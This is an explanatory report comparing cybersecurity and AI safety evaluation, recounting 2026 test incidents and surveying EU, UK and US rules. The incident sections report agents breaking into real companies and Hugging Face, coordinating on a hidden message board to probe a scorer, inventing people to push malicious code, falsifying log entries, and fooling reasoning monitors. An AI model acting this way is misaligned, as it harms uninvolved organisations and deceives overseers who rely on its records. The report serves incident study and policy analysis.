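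Neither kind of evaluation has a pass mark that everyone accepts. A security test that finds no weaknesses shows only that those testers found none in the time they had. Safety engineers in industry can set a limit on how often a protective device may fail when needed, such as once in 100 emergencies for a backup alarm, and design the device to meet it. Khlaaf considers this very hard for an AI model, which can fail in new ways that nobody has counted.

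Outsiders can do much security testing without inside access, since criminals regularly break into systems without it, but a safety evaluator who wants to know why a model did something needs the developer's help. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what investigators need includes the ability to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

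Many evaluators also depend on others to act on their findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings.

Security and safety can conflict over what to publish. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the owner of the affected system has had time to fix it. After a safety failure, outsiders want to see the full record of what the model did and wrote so that they can judge its motives. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it would release a transcript of one incident but withhold those of the others for the time being, to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

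Cybersecurity and safety evaluation differ most in the repairs that follow. An engineer can patch a software flaw and then repeat the attack to check that it no longer works. Retraining a model changes how often it misbehaves, but may never reduce the rate to zero. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a big improvement, but a security control that failed 30% of the time would be unacceptable. If the weights are not already public, a developer can also add filters, limit who may use the model or withdraw it.

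### Where they overlap

Prompt injection belongs to both fields. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email is an attack on the chain's agent, and the result may be a leaked delivery schedule, which is a security failure, or spoiled food, which is a safety failure. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to bypass a model's content filters and steal its training data. Some defences work for both fields, such as a fixed temperature limit in the freezer controller, which blocks a dangerous setting whether the agent has followed a criminal's instruction or made a mistake.

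The theft of model weights is a breach of confidentiality that also defeats most of the developer's safety measures, just as publishing the weights does.

Defences against theft can also help to contain a model. Anthropic now plans for the possibility that its models will hack their way out of its systems. In 2026 it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

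Safety monitoring also needs protection from attack, because a model might interfere with it. METR argues that companies should treat the tools that record what AI models do as critical to security, since models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In a cybersecurity evaluation of safety monitoring, reported in October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misalignment. They found several new weaknesses.

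Attackers also target safety evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models through METR's account, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds developers' secrets or has access to unreleased models would be a valuable target, so a safety rule that requires outside testing also creates a need to protect the evaluators.

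### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models under test had acted against real people and companies. Each case raised security questions about whether the test environment was isolated, what the model could reach, whom it affected and whether they had been told. It also raised safety questions about why the model continued, what it understood and whether it would do the same again.

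The second set of questions is harder to answer because a harmful act does not prove a harmful motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found innocent explanations. For instance, a model may have misread its instructions. Investigators therefore have to test possible explanations instead of inferring the motive from the damage.

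#### Anthropic's four disclosures

Anthropic's first inquiry was quick and mainly about security. The company began reviewing its tests on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, which had built the test environments. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

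This inquiry traced the break-ins to the accidental internet connection and found that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic also tentatively concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic found the second conclusion somewhat reassuring but warned that three incidents were not an experiment.

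The September assessment cast doubt on both. Investigators restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence, and observed what the models did next.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the investigators made it clearer that the surroundings were real, it became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise it as real. These experiments helped change Anthropic's mind about the incident. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer.

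The newest model, an internal research system, stopped its attack in the original run but continued it in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue.

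A security inquiry alone would have identified the open connection as the only cause and closing it as the only remedy. The safety inquiry found that the models would need different remedies if a connection were left open again. Clear instructions about what was off limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have explained them away.

The safety inquiry also had limits. Anthropic was assessing its own products, could not find a single root cause in the models' training, and had only weak evidence from their internal workings. The newer models attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the simulation.

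A study of motives also cannot show how many incidents there were. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then read more closely. Anthropic found no other case as serious. A model's motive also doesn't matter much to a company whose passwords it has stolen. The company needs to know quickly which passwords to change.

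An inquiry should not rely too heavily on what a model writes about its reasons. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

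#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's security staff discovered its incident on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They ended the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions by agents outside the limits of the test, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total is a poor guide to how often agents exceed the limits.

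In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm.

In this case, investigators who asked only the usual security questions, such as whether the isolation had worked as designed, might have been reassured and looked no further. No model had escaped, no agent had attacked AISI's own systems, and AISI had opened the internet connection itself so that the agents could download tools.

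Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Errors in some prompts had led agents to believe that they could not solve the task by permitted means, which may have pushed them towards other methods. But some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

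The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of new AI tools. That explanation fits AISI poorly, because AISI sells no models and admits in its report that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved and had no live monitoring designed for the test.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case shows most clearly how a security repair can fail to address the real problem. In May, agents in training that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, and some found a way onto the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed.

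The next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash had not known about the message board or understood what the messages meant. Their repairs were sensible, but nobody had dealt with why the agents were misusing the store.

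OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first described the break-in as "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The security findings were serious. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

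Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

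METR also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check for honesty, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

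The test is part of the explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A security team would look for a better barrier around the test, while a safety team would also remove the impossible tasks or train the models to say when they can't solve one.

METR's inquiry covered only about a week and left out the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and often found them unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. A safety inquiry depends on secure logs,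 because the study of motives might have been worthless if more of the record had been false.

#### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta has also said that one of its models broke into real systems during testing, Axios reports. Google confirmed a similar case in September, in which Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

Comparing cases can reveal a cause that no single company would see. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also been given internet access in supposedly isolated tests because of a configuration mistake at Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents show a weakness in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent failures by models, since the same partner had built all four tests. This matters for security because one supplier's mistake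 can affect several developers at once. A supplier's mistake doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own test environment, or AISI's incident, in which the connection was deliberate.

### Whether to combine them

Khlaaf would make threat modelling one part of a broader safety assessment, which has the advantage of starting from the harm. An assessor who begins with spoiled food will look for every possible cause, whether a criminal, a broken compressor or an agent trying to save electricity. This approach would also have suited the test incidents, in which the danger came from the system under test and not from an outsider.

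But such an assessment could miss some security failures. A stolen customer list may injure nobody, and the harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. Safety methods also work best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them for a general-purpose model without adapting those methods considerably. Limiting the assessment to particular uses makes the task manageable, but a developer releasing a model to millions of people can't foresee every use.

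Cisco's single framework for security and safety lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques for reaching them and 25 categories of harmful content. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers already work across both security and safety, so defenders who separate them will miss some attacks. OpenAI's experience in July supports a similar point about staff, because the people who repaired the store lacked information that others in the company had.

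However, putting security and safety in one catalogue does not necessarily join them. Cisco defines AI safety as helping to ensure systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, which is close to the definition Khlaaf rejects. The framework mentions collusion between agents, but the technical part of the catalogue is organised by attackers' goals, so an assessor would have to decide where to put Mythos 5, which had no attacker behind it. Cisco also sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to present safety as something a security framework can cover. Jackson and colleagues agree that no single tradition is enough for modelling AI risk, but they think researchers are still building the combined approach.

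There are practical reasons to keep cybersecurity and safety evaluation separate. Khlaaf's complaint about red teaming shows that shared vocabulary can make one kind of test look like another. Security staff also want to fix the vulnerability and restore the system, while people studying a model's motives need the evidence preserved. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store, it erased messages that might have warned it of what was coming. Separate inquiries can also correct each other, as when METR questioned OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked.

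Separate teams work only if they share what they know, and OpenAI's did not share enough. OpenAI has since said it will centralise incident response, expand monitoring and speed up its alignment work. Specialists who ask different questions but report to the same place would avoid the worst problems of both separate and combined teams.

The last option is to put security first. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. But the government also said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the decision to leave out bias. The bank's unfair loan decisions, for instance, could do widespread harm without involving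 a criminal or a hostile state.

There is a good case for the government's priorities. Criminals and spies are already using AI, whereas some of the dangers that safety researchers study have appeared only in tests. It is also much easier to check a security measure, such as whether a network is isolated, than to check whether a model is reckless. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar regards the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment that familiar security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented its own four incidents.

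Anthropic also points out that containment does not address why a model acted as it did. The institute's own experience is another reason not to take its new name too literally. The most troubling part of its incident, seventeen months after the name change, was that an agent deceived people without being instructed to. The institute is examining the case as both a cybersecurity and an alignment problem.

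Isolation also works much better for a test than for a product. Anthropic can cut a test environment off from the internet and still learn what a model can do. But the supermarket chain's agent has to read suppliers' emails and control the freezers, so the chain also has to know how the agent will behave while connected.

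## How European and British rules use threat assessments

The supermarket chain can decide how thoroughly to check its AI agent, unless a law dictates this. Such a law can use a threat assessment in five ways.

| Use of the assessment | Example |
|---|---|
| A reason to legislate | Evidence of frequent attacks on hospitals persuades a parliament to set security rules for them. |
| A trigger for duties | Officials judge a supplier to be high-risk, and phone companies have to remove its equipment. |
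| The content of a standard | Experts turn a list of known attacks into a list of required defences. |
| A duty on companies | A manufacturer has to work out how someone could attack its product before selling it. |
| Evidence in enforcement | A regulator uses test results to show that a developer ignored a danger. |

A mistaken assessment does more damage in some of these uses than in others. A parliament that acts on an exaggerated forecast can amend the law later, but a supplier that loses its customers because officials misjudged it may never win them back. The supplier will therefore want to see the evidence, some of which may be secret.

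### The 5G precedent

The EU's longest experience of this kind is with phone networks. In March 2019 the European Commission asked every member state to assess the risks of 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks, before operators built it on a large scale. Governments submitted their results in July, drawing on the work of telecoms regulators and intelligence services. On 9 October they published a joint report, *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2019).

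The report follows ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks. It covers the threats, the likely attackers, the most sensitive parts of the network, the weaknesses in them, and scenarios that combine these. Governments worried most about network failure, spying on traffic, tampering with traffic, and attacks that pass through the network to damage other systems. Hardly anyone was using 5G yet, so the assessors had to guess what people would later depend on it for.

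Much of this is ordinary threat modelling, but the report also considers whether a foreign government might put pressure on a supplier, which a data flow diagram would not show. Assessors can look at the supplier's ownership, its links with its government and the laws of its home country. The report names Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia as the main suppliers of equipment but doesn't label any company high-risk. That probably helped 28 governments agree on the text, but it left each of them to make the hardest decision, whether a supplier is high-risk, on its own.

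In January 2020 the member states agreed on a "toolbox" of measures based on the assessment. The most contentious was to assess each supplier's risk and restrict the high-risk ones, for example by keeping their equipment out of the most sensitive parts of the network. The toolbox was voluntary, and TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’* reports that member states applied it unevenly. According to the Commission, only ten had restricted high-risk suppliers by June 2023.

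In January 2026 the Commission proposed making the approach compulsory by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment, and the rules would also cover fixed and satellite networks. The revision is part of a wider package that, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026), would create a common way to identify supply-chain risks across critical sectors.

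The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. EU governments dropped this idea because they feared economic retaliation from China, according to Politico reporting cited in TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. They kept the power to ban equipment from individual companies.

Governments also disagree about whether the EU may make such decisions. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that several of them asked for a legal opinion. An adviser to the EU's highest court has concluded, in a case involving the phone company Elisa Eesti, that the EU can't determine what a member state's security requires. The proposal was still under negotiation in the second half of 2026, seven years after the assessment that led to it.

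In the 5G case, governments agreed on the threats within months but spent years arguing about what to do. The delay did limited harm to the assessment, because phone networks change slowly and the main suppliers have mostly stayed the same. AI assessments go out of date faster. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would give attackers little help with moving through a network, and that judgement held for only a little over two years.

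### Supply-chain assessments under NIS2

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, turned the 5G exercise into a standing procedure. It sets security duties for organisations such as power companies, hospitals, cloud providers and food wholesalers. Under Article 22, the Commission chooses a critical technology product or service after consulting national authorities and ENISA. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which those authorities meet, may then assess the supply chain behind it. As with 5G, the assessors can consider a foreign government's influence over a supplier as well as technical flaws.

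Article 21 gives the results some legal force, because organisations have to take them into account when they decide how to secure their supply chains. A power company wouldn't automatically have to drop a supplier that the group had criticised, but it would find it hard to defend ignoring the warning if attackers then got in through that supplier's equipment.

The group could use Article 22 to examine Europe's dependence on a few foreign AI developers. Csernatoni and Pawlak regard this dependence as a serious weakness because the US government can change the terms on which Europeans use American models. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order effectively shut down two Anthropic models for all customers. A European hospital that relied on one of them would have lost access to it without any attack.

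### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, dates from 2024. Its strictest rules for AI products apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps choose job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of electricity or heating.

Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must also defend against particular attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. In effect, lawmakers wrote part of the research literature's list of threats into the law.

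Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents* criticises this list for covering familiar attacks and leaving out prompt injection, the main danger for many agents. The effect of the omission may be limited, because the general requirement already covers attempts to alter an agent's outputs, such as a supplier hiding a command in an email. But a developer who works only through the named attacks could overlook prompt injection, and a regulator would have to base its case on the general wording.

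The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

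The regulation also clarifies an exemption for older designs. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The exemption spares companies an expensive redesign, but a private buyer in 2031 could receive a system designed for the threats of 2027.

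Article 15 would probably not apply to the supermarket chain's agent. The agent may be a safety component under the amended definition, because its failure could make customers ill. But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a listed use or to certain regulated products, and the list includes heating but not food refrigeration. The same model could therefore be high-risk in a heating plant like the one attackers struck in Poland, but not in a supermarket chain with hundreds of stores.

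### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers can calculate this number before testing a model's hacking ability. The threshold is simple to apply but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, especially as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

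Once a model qualifies, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, including with people who deliberately try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers. These duties apply to foreign developers too, because the Act's first articles, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market.

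The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers hacking by AI, which Article 55 doesn't mention. Independent experts drew up the code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. It names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation of people. Cyber offence is the risk that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the search for software flaws or making attacks much easier for beginners.

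For each risk, a signatory gathers outside evidence such as incident records and expert forecasts. It then tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. The outside evidence can include an ENISA report or an NCSC forecast, but no rule requires the developer to agree with it. The developer also sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but must justify it. Jackson and colleagues' complaint about vague thresholds applies here too, because two companies could both follow the code and set different limits.

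The code also requires a threat assessment in the older sense, so each signatory has to state which attackers its security should withstand, including outsiders who don't work for a government and the company's own staff. If someone steals the model's weights, the company should report the theft within five days of learning of it. The limit is two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

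Signing the code is voluntary. If the Commission considers a code adequate, developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they do. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55 and needs another way to show that it does.

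The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. As ENISA explains, the office can now investigate developers, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The office can also evaluate models itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous ones.

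The AI Office has similar powers over many products built on these models, such as an assistant made by the model's developer. Under the July amendments, it can order a company to explain how such a product works and to keep all relevant data. An order to keep data could prevent a loss of evidence like the one that occurred when OpenAI erased its agents' messages.

To punish a developer for underestimating its model's hacking ability, the AI Office will need tests that hold up in court. The developer could object that the office had used the wrong tools or an unrealistic network, and this would be hard to refute because there are no agreed criteria for such tests. ENISA has proposed EU-wide benchmarks for advanced models that include cyber ranges, measures of how well a model exploits flaws, and simulated attacks with several linked steps. These would give the office and the developer a common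 test, though they might still disagree over it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from office software to networked freezer controllers. Manufacturers must assess each product's cybersecurity risks, use the results when designing it and keep the assessment up to date.

Some high-risk AI systems will fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. To avoid duplication, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Lawmakers copied this rule into the AI Act in July 2026 to make it more visible. The rule doesn't cover Article 15's other requirements, such as that high-risk systems be accurate and cope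 with errors.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first rules for high-risk AI take effect. But manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event to ENISA and a national incident response team since 11 September 2026.

| Event | First warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |
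| A severe incident affects the product's security | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. The duty also covers products sold before the main requirements apply, which matters for old industrial equipment. The attack on French supermarkets came a month after the reporting duty took effect. If the attackers exploited a flaw in the refrigeration controllers, the manufacturer had to report it within a day of finding out, even if it had stopped supporting those controllers years earlier. But the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to repair equipment it sold before December 2027.

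A report about an unrepaired flaw would be valuable to criminals, so the national team that receives it can delay passing it to other countries, under conditions set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). ENISA worries that reports will multiply under the new rules just as AI produces more attacks, and that national teams may face more urgent cases than they can handle. It wants governments to decide in advance which cases come first.

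Despite these problems, the reports should improve the evidence for threat assessments, because they will cover flaws that a manufacturer would rather not discuss. However, the public may see only totals.

### ENISA's role and the gaps in Europe's rules

ENISA's formal role is to advise and collect information. It has a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum, helps with assessments under NIS2 and receives reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. It also drafts cybersecurity certification schemes, and a certificate under one of them can serve as evidence that a high-risk system meets Article 15 of the AI Act. ENISA can't approve or ban an AI model, or fine its provider. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

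ENISA's July 2026 paper on frontier AI is for information only, according to its legal notice. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025), a panel of outside experts, noted that much of the AI work it proposed would need the AI Office's cooperation. It urged ENISA to build lasting expertise instead of adding separate AI projects to its programme.

Csernatoni and Pawlak think Europe's rules were written for predictable software and human attackers. A certifier can test an ordinary program once because its behaviour will stay much the same. An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and which tools it has, so it may pass a test and then do something dangerous in a different setting. They give the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which summarised confidential emails for weeks in early 2026 because a coding error let it bypass the controls meant to stop it. No intruder was involved, and Copilot was using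 access that its owners had given it.

They also argue that the rules place too much responsibility on developers and too little on deployers, the organisations that put AI to use. They want minimum requirements for agents in critical sectors, including limits on what an agent may do, records of its actions, and a way to suspend it if its behaviour changes. They also want ENISA to lead a system in which organisations report strange behaviour by agents. An agent that starts copying files at night in one hospital may be malfunctioning, but the same report from 20 hospitals would suggest an attack.

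This criticism is partly too harsh. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, assign people to oversee them and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. But those duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, and they won't apply to an agent outside the high-risk categories. The supermarket chain might have general security duties under NIS2 if it also runs a wholesale business, but no EU rule specifically requires it to record what its agent does to the freezers.

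The AI Act still has no separate rules for agents. The July 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to check. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists seven other EU laws that may apply to an agent's provider alongside the AI Act, as well as rules for particular industries. A company could comply with all of these and still lack clear instructions on what its agent may do unsupervised.

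### Britain's voluntary code

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally requires AI developers to evaluate their models. Of the provisions they found, 22% were in binding law and the rest were in documents such as guidance, codes and strategies.

Britain's main document on the security of AI systems, the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, is also voluntary. Companies are free to ignore it, even though it uses "shall" for the most important requirements, as a law would. The British government published the code in January 2025, drawing on guidelines for building secure AI that the NCSC and CISA had published in November 2023 and that agencies in many other countries had endorsed. Its 13 principles cover a system from its design to the disposal of its data.

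Later in 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, which became the basis for a full European standard, EN 304 223. An assessment by a British agency has therefore shaped a standard that companies across Europe can use. Following the standard doesn't prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act. But a customer can require a supplier to follow EN 304 223 by contract.

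One of the code's principles requires developers and operators to model the threats to their system and manage the risks, and to do so again when they change its settings. This requirement should stay current longer than a fixed list of attacks, because a company that repeats its threat modelling can take new entries in catalogues such as MITRE's into account without waiting for the code to be amended. But a careless company can model threats badly and still claim to have followed the principle.

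Another principle is that operators should monitor how a system behaves in use, which is close to what Csernatoni and Pawlak want from the EU. The supermarket chain would follow this principle by logging its agent's actions and looking for unusual ones, such as a change to every freezer in the middle of the night.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make more of Britain's rules legally binding, but for the operators of services rather than the developers of AI. It would update 2018 regulations that cover sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would extend those regulations to large data centres and to companies that run other organisations' computer systems. These organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account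 within 72 hours.

Ministers could also order a regulated organisation to take specific steps against a threat to national security. A threat assessment would then directly trigger a duty, much as it would for high-risk phone suppliers in the EU. The organisation might have to spend a lot of money because of intelligence it isn't allowed to see.

The Bill as introduced did not cover food retailers, so it would have given the supermarket chain no new duties. By October 2026 the Bill had reached the House of Lords, and the government was considering additions on AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyberattack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government said it would consider stronger protections against AI threats and how organisations could identify and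 report serious AI incidents and near misses.

Requiring reports of near misses would improve AI incident rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's and California's rules that found no such duty. Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from near collisions between planes, and an incident in which an AI agent almost damages a power station could be just as informative.

The government's firmest commitments were financial. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it promised £120m for the AI Security Institute and £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond to out-of-control AI agents. Two trials had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. This spending will help Britain detect dangerous AI, but it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. Schwab and colleagues found that in most of the places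 they studied, governments were likewise building the capacity to observe advanced models without imposing duties on the companies that make them.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Polo said even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services, instead of AI companies.

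The government could reply that it has limited power over companies based elsewhere. Narayan acknowledged that much of the technology Britain depends on comes from abroad, and the AI Security Institute tests major American models before release only because their developers allow it. Schwab and colleagues describe a similar argument from the researcher Anton Leicht that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how AI is used. On this view, Britain would achieve more by telling hospitals how to control AI agents than by trying to regulate how American companies build them.

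But that argument doesn't justify leaving developers out of incident reporting, which would only require them to disclose what they know. If only victims had to report incidents, the two organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's models breaking in would have had nothing to report.

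## How the United States uses cyber capability to decide which AI models to review

Unlike Britain, the United States is home to most of the companies whose models worry its security agencies. In 2026 the US government began identifying powerful models by how well they can hack, whereas the EU identifies them by the amount of computing used to train them.

The immediate cause of the executive order was Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Anthropic announced it in April and gave access only to selected partners, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The model identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order would have required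 checks before release. Another draft, which President Trump abandoned in May, would have given the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June makes review voluntary and gives the government 30 days.

### What section 3 of the order does

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review of AI models.

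Their first task was to build a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. The order doesn't define the term any other way, so a developer can't tell from the text whether its model is covered.

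A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before this early release, and the public release may be much later.

The early access is meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. The order separately sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how vulnerabilities are found and repairs distributed. A month is not long for this work if other organisations find flaws as fast as the one ENISA described. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

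Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models, but section 5 doesn't affect any power an agency has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version.

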